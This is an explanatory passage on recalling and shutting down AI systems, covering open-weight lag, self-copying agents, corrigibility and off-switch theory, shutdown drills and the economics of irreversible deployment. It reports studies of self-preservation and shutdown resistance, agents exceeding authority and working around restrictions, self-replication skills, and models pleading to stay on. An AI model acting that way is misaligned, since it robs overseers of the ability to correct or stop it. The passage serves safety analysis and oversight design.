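Most people will stop using an old model because a better one has come out. This may reduce the number of copies in daily use by more than any recall could, and it prevents most accidents. But it doesn't affect people who keep the old model because of what it can do.

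### How much time withdrawing a hosted model buys

A provider can switch off a hosted model, but an open-weight developer may soon publish an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (those whose developers keep the weights private) by four months on average since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines many tests into one score.

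The lag is longer for some skills. In July 2026 AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists the newest estimate for hacking, published on 16 October, as 6 to 7 months. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so these estimates don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

The lag runs from the day the closed model comes out. The time that a withdrawal gains is therefore roughly

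time gained = lag − age of the model when withdrawn

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. If the suspension had been permanent, a similarly capable open-weight model would still have been in circulation between October 2026 and January 2027, assuming open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months. With the same lag, withdrawing a model six months after its release would leave at most a month before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

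These figures are averages, and the next gap could be longer. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US government's testers at CAISI thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Withdrawing a model early might even lengthen the lag, because developers would lose access to its answers, which they can use to train new models (a method called distillation). But a withdrawal gains nothing if a rival company already offers a closed model with the same ability.

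AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The fixes then have to reach users. In an October 2026 test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet gone out to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A few months' delay helps an organisation much less if it takes a year to install updates.

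### Agents that copy themselves

People have to copy an open-weight model, or at least set up a program to do it. An agent that could obtain computers and install itself on them would add copies while officials were still removing the old ones. If N is the number of running copies, r the copying rate and d the removal rate, the simplest description is

dN/dt = (r − d)N

The number of copies after time t is then N₀e^((r − d)t), where N₀ is the starting number. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and defenders remove them at a rate of 0.25 a week, or about 250 a week initially.

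| Case | Copying rate per week | Removal rate per week | Copies after 10 weeks | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 0.10 | 0.25 | 223 | Fewer than 1 |
| Growing | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1,649 | About 13,500 |

In the growing case, the defenders would be removing about 3,400 copies a week by the end of the year, but the number of copies would still be rising. Conficker shrank, but slowly. Its numbers between 2010 and 2015 imply r − d was about −0.36 a year, or −0.007 a week.

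The equation treats all copies as equally easy to remove, which is optimistic. Suppose that every copy makes new ones at a rate of 0.10 a week. Of the 1,000 copies, 900 are easy to find, and defenders remove them at 0.30 a week. The other 100 are well hidden, as are the copies they make, and defenders remove these at only 0.05 a week. By the fourteenth week the total is down to about 256, and the defenders might reasonably think they are winning. After a year it is about 1,350, nearly all of them hidden. In reality a shortage of money or suitable computers would slow the growth at some point.

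How easily copies can be stopped depends largely on where the model runs. An agent built on a hosted model might copy only its scaffolding and keep sending requests to the provider through stolen accounts. The provider could then stop every copy at once by switching off the model. To run independently, the agent would need the model's weights. Developers of closed models try to protect these, but an agent built on an open-weight model could simply download them.

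#### What the tests have found

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests whether models have the separate skills that self-copying would require. Its 20 evaluations cover four areas: getting hold of model weights, installing them on other computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the new computers. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best of the seven models in the first round had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. All seven models failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

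In a later report, AISI tracked results on 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

AISI still considered these models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete all the steps in order, undetected. The tests were simplified and often used simulated services. A model that fails them probably can't copy itself, but one that passes them all might still fail at the whole task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

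A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether attempts are noticed. If each of four independent steps worked 60 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. If ten attempts went undisturbed, the chance of at least one success would be about 75 per cent.

AISI ran these tests on models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the intrusions of 2026 suggest that newer agents are better at breaking into other people's computers. Installing a very large model on those computers and keeping it running is much harder than breaking in, but the 2025 results are too old to be very reassuring.

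#### Last resorts

Governments would have few good options if such agents spread worldwide faster than anyone could remove them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found none of them reliable and expected severe collateral damage. He told Vox that people propose such wild options as though they were viable.

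The growth equation helps explain why an internet shutdown might disappoint. It would reduce both the copying rate and the removal rate, because defenders use the same network to find infected machines and send out fixes. Officials also might not know whom they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by AI agents, one of the main needs was to work out who was responsible.

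### The case for open weights

The features that make published weights impossible to recall are also reasons to publish them. An operator can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it because no provider can change it or take it away. A hospital with its own copy would have a fallback if a government ordered its usual hosted model switched off. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on this. People who worry that a company or government might abuse the power to withdraw AI systems also have good reason to want some systems that nobody can withdraw.

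Open weights have already helped in one emergency, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both could be right, since most hospitals lack specialists like Hugging Face's, who can put a new model to work within hours.

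The benefits easily justify publishing most models, which can't do much harm whoever uses them. The case is weaker for a model that would let a single malicious user do enormous damage, because the hospital could use a less capable model as its fallback and researchers could study the dangerous one under supervision.

### What registries and hosting rules could recover

A government could require larger organisations to register the open-weight models they run. If someone found a fault, officials could warn the operators and point them to a corrected version, much as carmakers wrote to owners of cars with Takata airbags. This would work well for ordinary mistakes. The bakery chain would not want to keep an agent that confuses pallets with sacks, and would probably replace it within the week. But the records would go out of date, as car registrations do, and people who meant to misuse a model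 would not register it.

Governments could reach some of those people through hosting companies, by requiring online libraries to remove a model and cloud companies to refuse to run it. These rules would have the most effect on the largest models, which need expensive hardware that few people own. However, cloud companies would have to inspect their customers' private files to enforce the rules against altered versions, and companies in other countries might not take part. Expensive hardware also becomes less necessary over time. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

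Suppose that 10,000 operators each run a copy of a faulty model, 7,000 of them on large clouds, and that hosting rules shut down 90 per cent of the cloud copies. That leaves 3,700 running copies and an unknown number stored on disks. If the fault makes agents overpay for flour, the rules have prevented about 63 per cent of the harm, which is worthwhile. But if the fault helps criminals attack hospitals, the remaining copies may be more than enough for the attacks, and the attackers are likely to be among the operators still running them.

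Governments have done little to prepare for either kind of fault. In August 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for checking the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not yet cover open ones. Developers could offer a new model only as a hosted service for its first few months, so that they could still withdraw it if a serious fault turned up in that time.

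## When a system or its users resist withdrawal

Unlike a defective airbag, an AI agent pursuing a goal could in principle work against its own withdrawal. People who like a model may also resist its withdrawal. In August 2025, OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of a model within days because ChatGPT subscribers complained.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a chess program whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. The bakery chain's agent could reach the same conclusion, because Thursday's flour won't arrive if the finance director switches the agent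 off at noon.

The argument has four premises, and people can deny each of them:

1. The system chooses its actions by how well they advance a goal.
2. Stopping the system would leave that goal less fully achieved.
3. The system can work this out and has some way to make a stop less likely.
4. Nothing else that the system values, such as obeying people, outweighs the gain from carrying on.

A non-agentic predictor has no goal that continued operation would serve, so it has no such reason to resist shutdown. Good security can leave an agent with no means of resisting. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends giving the agent the goal of being shut down. If it escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The usual objection is that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving badly, although Goldstein thinks this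 problem is not so serious.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that staying switched on may help a system with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. He adds that anyone using the argument to predict human extinction has to show that a system would resist even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe that would also ruin most of the goals it might have. That is a fair criticism of the argument about extinction. But a withdrawal can fail when much less is at stake. An agent could still be hard to stop if it wrongly thought it was saving the week's bread.

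### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a shutdown button would have to achieve. The agent should do its job until someone presses the button, and then stop. It should have no reason to prevent the press or to bring it about, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

One obvious approach is to reward the agent for stopping, but Soares and colleagues proved that the wrong reward creates a new problem. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from working undisturbed and sees a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. For a cost of one point, which it pays only if it carries on working, it can cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. (These figures are invented.) If *c* is the reward for stopping after a press, its options are worth

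Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*

Prevent a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*

Provoke a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*

The agent does best by preventing the press if the reward *c* is below 7.75 and by provoking it if *c* is above 10.25. If interfering carried no penalty, the only safe reward would be exactly 10, the amount the agent expects to lose by stopping. Designers would have to adjust the reward whenever that expectation changed.

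Even an exact match is fragile, because an agent that doesn't care whether it is stopped has no reason to keep the button working. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a tiny benefit, such as another use for the button's parts, could be enough to make the agent disable the button.

Soares and colleagues also saw little promise in penalising deception and tampering, because an agent that still gains from avoiding shutdown would have a reason to look for a method the penalties don't cover. They thought it better to build a system that has no reason to look for such a method.

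### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests making the agent unsure of what people want, so that it would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it had misjudged something. In the paper's model, an agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

Suppose the bakery's agent is considering a bulk order. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the order is worth +10 to the bakery and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. A faultless overseer would approve every good order and stop every bad one. The agent's choices are then worth

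Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Stop: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the overseer's decision gives the agent information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that deferring to a faultless overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

If the agent is certain that the order is worth +10 and the overseer wrongly stops one good order in five, deferring is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so the agent no longer has a reason to defer. The middle row of the table assumes that the overseer also approves one bad order in five.

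| Agent's belief | Overseer | Act | Stop | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Never wrong | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | Wrong one time in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Certain of +10 | Wrong one time in five | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring to the imperfect overseer is better than acting until the agent is about 89 per cent sure that the order is good. An agent should sometimes override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent overconfident in its own judgement would treat a competent adult much like the toddler.

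Making the agent as unsure as possible about what the person wants is no solution, because the agent would then be of little use. The model also assumes that the agent can learn what the person wants only from that person's decision. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

#### Overseers who know less and agents with faults

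Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the agent has and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the agent don't have all the same information. Suppose the bakery's agent knows that a flour mill has burned down but can't tell the manager. It may expect her to cancel an order that she would approve if she knew about the fire, which gives it a reason to bypass her even though she is acting sensibly.

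A person's choices may also reveal too little about their goals. Suppose an agent thinks a manager is equally likely to care most about saving money or about never running out of flour. If she wants to save money, the only sensible purchase is one large sack. If she wants never to run out, either one large sack or two small ones would be equally good. When she buys the large sack, the agent should become no more than 67 per cent confident that she wants to save money, however rational she is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that confidence is limited in this way whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another.

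Carey's main criticism is that the agent may be uncertain about the wrong things. In his example, a programming error reverses a sign in the agent's description of what people value. In 5 per cent of cases, this leads the agent to do something that loses people 50 points, which it counts as a gain whatever they tell it. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5 points in a game where the best possible result is 2, so people would do better not to play. Telling the agent to stop doesn't help, because it treats the instruction as irrelevant to its decision. People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but that mistake may also remove the agent's reason to obey.

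Carey would add a small, separate shutdown module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for engineers to check rigorously. In his example, this raises the value of the game to 0.9. The loss returns if the agent can avoid the situations where the module works, so the agent also needs a small incentive to keep the module.

Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and that an agent that cares at all about people should take this into account. He compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds in the street but drops it when told.

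Thorstad uses the comparison to challenge a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would care once they had asked it to stop.

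Carey and Thorstad could both be right, because Thorstad's reasoning covers agents with roughly sound values and Carey's module is for agents without them. Since nobody can be sure beforehand which kind they have built, the module seems worth having.

Some researchers propose removing the agent's reason to resist. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train simple agents to do well in a run of any given length but to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. He objects that longer runs are often more useful. If a short run earned 2 points and a long one earned 10, an ordinary agent would choose the long run, while a neutral one would pick each half the time and average 6. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often agents would otherwise resist.

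### Do AI models resist shutdown?

Several of the thirteen language models tested sometimes interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a task, according to *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether this was self-preservation or confusion about instructions.

A team at Google DeepMind favours confusion over self-preservation as the explanation for models resisting shutdown. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* points out that the models had to complete a task and also accept a shutdown that would interrupt it, without knowing which mattered more. When the team warned Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance that it should allow the shutdown, it complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the team also said that the shutdown took priority, it complied in all 1,000, and it still did so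 when told that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied every time when given the clearer instructions.

A critic replied in the comments that Omohundro's argument still predicts this behaviour, because a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if it can work out in each task that a shutdown would get in the way. Clear instructions can override that reasoning in situations people foresee, the critic added, but nobody can foresee every situation. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the worst long-term goals become much easier to avoid if people can set a model's priorities in plain language.

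Another commenter cited tests by Anthropic in which most models took harmful action against their own replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the new model had the same priorities. These actions are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. Anthropic suspected that the models acted from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

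Thorstad thinks the results from Schlatter and his colleagues provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the experiments used one kind of task, nothing serious was at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model, Grok 4. But Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of runs even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

The reason an agent resists matters to developers choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions will fix confusion but may not fix self-preservation. It matters less to an operator trying to stop an agent that is still placing orders. The DeepMind result is encouraging, but a model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, as many as 300 of 100,000 agents might ignore an order to stop.

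All of these models date from 2025, and the newer evidence is mostly about agents that exceed their authority. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes an evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. After noticing unusual data transfers, AISI successfully ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had worked around restrictions during evaluations and ordinary internal use, with minimal effects outside the company.

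An agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task might treat a stop order the same way, though neither case involved a refusal to shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### When users want to keep a model

An agent might also avoid shutdown by persuading people to leave it on. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts this as a form of shutdown resistance, along with pleading, bargaining and playing on the user's guilt. But users can become attached to a model even if it does none of these things.

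When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's main model for over a year. Many users objected. Some had built creative work around GPT-4o, and others found its replacement cold or said they had lost a friend. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so. The company said it had restored the model after the earlier withdrawal because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said its newer models now had better personalities and more ways to customise them, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

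That percentage makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. It would mean that 100,000 people chose GPT-4o for every 100 million who used ChatGPT in a day. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share was higher among people who could.

Users' resistance delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, during which OpenAI changed its newer models to suit the people who had complained. This was a sensible way to retire a model that the company only wanted to replace, but the same delay could have been harmful if OpenAI had been withdrawing the model because it was dangerous. OpenAI could complete the retirement because GPT-4o was a hosted model, so users had no copies to run.

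Businesses that depend on agents would probably have more at stake than GPT-4o's admirers, and more money to fight a withdrawal. Companies that had replaced their staff with agents might resist for as long as DuPont resisted limits on CFCs.

### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests whether agents stop when told to, by checking that they are no longer doing anything and can no longer get into the systems they were using. An acknowledgement of the order doesn't prove either. In a hypothetical example from Eurasia Review, a military logistics system's screen confirms a stop order while another agent, working through a separate service, keeps redirecting shipments. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey.

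Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how a drill could work at a broadband company. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated jobs, including a message to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently that:

- the queued jobs did not run;
- the agent's credentials no longer work;
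- any tasks it had passed to other agents have ended;
- the logs recorded what happened.

Tsipursky would also give agents credentials that expire at a fixed time, and apply the same limits to any agent that receives delegated work. Expiry limits the damage if nobody manages to cancel the credentials.

Agents that work together should do the drill together, since testing them one at a time would miss the kind of coordination that preceded the Hugging Face attack. At the bakery, the ordering agent might stop correctly, but the delivery agent might then notice that flour was missing and ask the warehouse agent to buy some. The purchases would continue even though each agent would pass a test on its own.

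Organisations also need to repeat these checks. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. After an incident, companies should confirm that their monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents. A new model or tool would be another good reason for a drill, because either could give the agents a route that the last drill didn't cover.

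#### What passing would not prove

A small number of successful drills can't rule out occasional failures. A group of agents that fails to stop one time in 50 has about a 55 per cent chance of passing 30 drills in a row. Thirty passes would be good evidence only against failure rates of around one in ten or more.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a drill. In the DeepMind tests, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. An operator can run drills without warning and make the simulated jobs look ordinary, but can't be certain that the agents won't recognise them. A drill is therefore better evidence about the controls that block agents than about whether agents will stop when told to. A bank that rejects a cancelled payment card will do so whether or not the agent cooperates.

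The locks cover only the systems the operator controls. A drill at the bakery would not reach the copy a former consultant kept, or show what an agent might do after finding a credential nobody knew about.

It might not be clear who should give the order, either. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop an AI system built into a company's software. An organisation can settle this beforehand by naming someone and a deputy and having them give the order during the drill. Giving the order would still be much harder on a working day, when the shops are waiting for flour and there is no proof yet that anything is wrong.

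## Deciding whether to deploy when reversal is uncertain

An operator can rehearse withdrawing an agent many times and still not know whether a real withdrawal would work. It then has to choose whether to deploy the agent anyway or wait. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, and much of their disagreement is about how people find out whether a technology is dangerous.

### Option value

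Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined irreversible development. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they keep the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but they can't undo the logging if they later learn that the forest was worth far more standing. Arrow and Fisher would therefore reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for the choices it removes.

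That reduction reflects a form of option value that economists often call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, a choice that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn during the delay. If the authorities will know no more about the forest next year, waiting until then has no quasi-option value.

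A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if she doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, named this the irreversibility effect. The result is clearest for all-or-nothing decisions. Later economists found that it holds in fewer cases when a planner can choose how much to build.

Sunstein points out that permanence alone is not a reason for caution. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but does not call for a special protective policy.

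### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let companies use agents for a new kind of work. (All the figures are invented.) If it allows them now, they earn 10 in the first year. After that they earn 100 if they are safe, which has a probability of 0.9, or cost 1,000 if they are harmful. The first year's use shows which is true, so the government can try to withdraw harmful agents before the damage occurs. A successful withdrawal costs 20 and has probability *q*. Deploying now is worth

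10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × [20q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 98q

Suppose the government could wait a year and learn the truth without deploying anything. It would give up the first 10, then deploy safe agents and reject harmful ones. Waiting would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so deploying now is better only if *q* is above 90/98, or about 0.92.

That standard is hard to meet because withdrawal involves several steps. If someone must notice the harm, halt the agents and remove the copies, and the steps are independent, each needs about a 97 per cent chance of success. With a 90 per cent chance for each, *q* is only 0.73.

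The result changes if the government learns nothing by waiting. A year later it would face the same odds, without a trial year in which to spot the harm. Deploying then would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the government would do better to abstain, which is worth 0. Deploying now is worth 98*q*, so it is better than waiting for any *q* above 0.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes how much learning is worth to someone who has already waited from how much better waiting is than acting now. If *q* is 0.5, learning the truth is worth 90 to a government that has waited, because without that knowledge it would abstain and get 0. Deploying now is worth 49, so waiting is better by only 41.

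Most real decisions lie between these extremes. If tests during the year would catch harmful agents with probability λ and would never reject safe ones, waiting is worth 100λ − 10, or 0 if that is negative.

| Chance that tests catch harmful agents | Value of waiting | *q* needed to justify deploying now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | Above 0.92 |
| 75% | 65 | Above 0.66 |
| 50% | 40 | Above 0.41 |
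| 25% | 15 | Above 0.15 |
| 10% or less | 0 | Above 0 |

The result in the last row depends on the size of the harm. If the harm from harmful agents is 2,000 instead of 1,000, deploying now is worth 198*q* − 100, so *q* has to be above about 0.51 even when the government would learn nothing by waiting. If the harm could be large enough, a government needs a reliable way to reverse deployment, however it expects to learn.

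### Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors using it can't switch back. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage, and that people learn about the danger as time passes, so each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

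Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In one illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent.

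If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula implies that even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years before they start. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

Where the possible damage from a technology exceeds its benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster improvement increases the possible damage. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

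Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. They suggest taxing use, with higher taxes where it is harder to reverse, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

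The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 per cent, for example, by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The general argument for starting slowly doesn't depend on that exact number, but it works only if people can learn without using the technology.

### Gans's argument for learning through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption, using a two-period model in which people can discover harm only by using the technology. The chance of discovering it equals the share of possible use that they allow, so if they allow a harmful technology half of its full use, they have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the harm.

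Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. These figures are invented, and the second period is given 90 per cent of the weight of the first. A planner who could learn nothing should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 25 per cent. But if she puts the chance at one in three, and can learn from the first period whether the technology is harmful and then stop, she should deploy at full scale. She expects to lose 0.33 in the first period. She will continue only if the technology is harmless, so the second period is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Overall she expects to gain about 0.27.

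A decision-maker should be more careful if she can't stop later. Suppose she thinks the chance of harm is 25 per cent, the point at which benefit and damage balance. She should still deploy at full scale if she can reverse the deployment, but only at half scale if she can't, because she would learn nothing without deploying, and at full scale she would learn everything too late to act on it.

The table gives Gans's results compared with having no way to learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt on the present odds.

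| How people learn | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; mild pessimists may start small |
| In a laboratory, without use | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists still stay out |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than it first appears. All three would have an optimist slow down when use is hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early use might help people learn, and leave that possibility for future research.

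Gans's link between scale and learning seems too strict for many of the harms that agents might cause. In the earlier example of agents that manage household bills, a trial with 14,000 of a million households had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the extra insurance lapses. Under Gans's assumption, the chance would be 1.4 per cent. A small randomised trial can provide much of the information without a large commitment. It won't reveal harms that appear only when many agents interact, so his assumption is more plausible for those.

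### What waiting costs

The most obvious drawback of waiting is that people go without the agent's benefits in the meantime. If the first year's use in the worked example were worth 50 instead of 10, deploying now would be better once *q* was above 0.51. Some of these losses are permanent. An agent that chases up missed test results might save patients this year, and adopting it next year would be too late for them. Sunstein makes the same point about an oil project delayed by five years, which leaves people without oil they would have had during that time.

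Precautions can have irreversible effects too. Sunstein's example is climate policy. Cutting fossil fuel use means spending money that nobody can recover, and it may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own lasting risks. In *Paralyzing Principle* he argues that taking precautions against every risk would mean forbidding every option, including doing nothing. Similarly, if a strict rule on hosted models pushed some operators to open-weight models, their copies of those models would still exist after the government dropped the rule.

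The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, replies that the risks on each side are often very unequal. It says, for example, that saving energy to avoid drilling some offshore oil wells carries no appreciable risk. Sunstein doesn't treat his point as a general argument against precaution. He thinks waiting to learn makes sense only if people lose little by waiting, and he concluded that the irreversible damage from climate change justified large irreversible investments in preventing it.

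For most office work, the comparison probably favours a short wait. A bakery chain that adopts an ordering agent a year late misses out on a year of savings, which it can do without. The hospital has a harder decision because people may die whether it deploys or waits. Sunstein also notes that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from financial losses. The −1,000 in the worked example could stand for deaths, stolen medical records or unpaid invoices, and a government might reasonably refuse to treat these as interchangeable.

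#### Rivals who deploy anyway

Waiting also does less good if others deploy anyway. If foreign companies would cause half of the harm whatever the government did, neither waiting nor withdrawing could prevent that half, and the *q* needed to justify deploying now falls from 0.92 to about 0.83. If they would cause 80 per cent of the harm, it falls to about 0.56. Foreign companies therefore have to account for most of the harm before they change the decision much.

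A company may see waiting differently from a government. If a company waits and a competitor takes its customers, the company loses a great deal, but those customers still get the service. A government can also make all its domestic companies wait together, which removes much of their fear of falling behind each other. It has less influence over companies abroad, although countries can make staying out of an agreement expensive, as they did with the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

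Anyone who waits can also learn from what happens to rivals who deploy. This works only if the rivals report what goes wrong, and the intrusions of 2026 suggest that they may not do so promptly.

### Moving from a predictor to agents

Under the Scientist AI proposal, people would use a non-agentic predictor before deploying agents. The value of this waiting period depends on what they could learn from the predictor. At the bakery chain, it could suggest each order while a buyer decides whether to place it. At 300 order lines a day, the buyer would have 9,000 suggestions to check over 30 days. If the predictor made a serious mistake once in 1,000 lines, the buyer could expect about nine serious mistakes in that time. If it made one in 10,000 lines, there would be about a 59 per cent chance of at least one serious mistake.

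This stage would reveal confusing catalogues, bad stock figures and poor forecasts at little risk, because the buyer can reject a bad suggestion. The staff could also ask the predictor what might go wrong if an agent had access to the payment account, and which of those problems they couldn't reverse.

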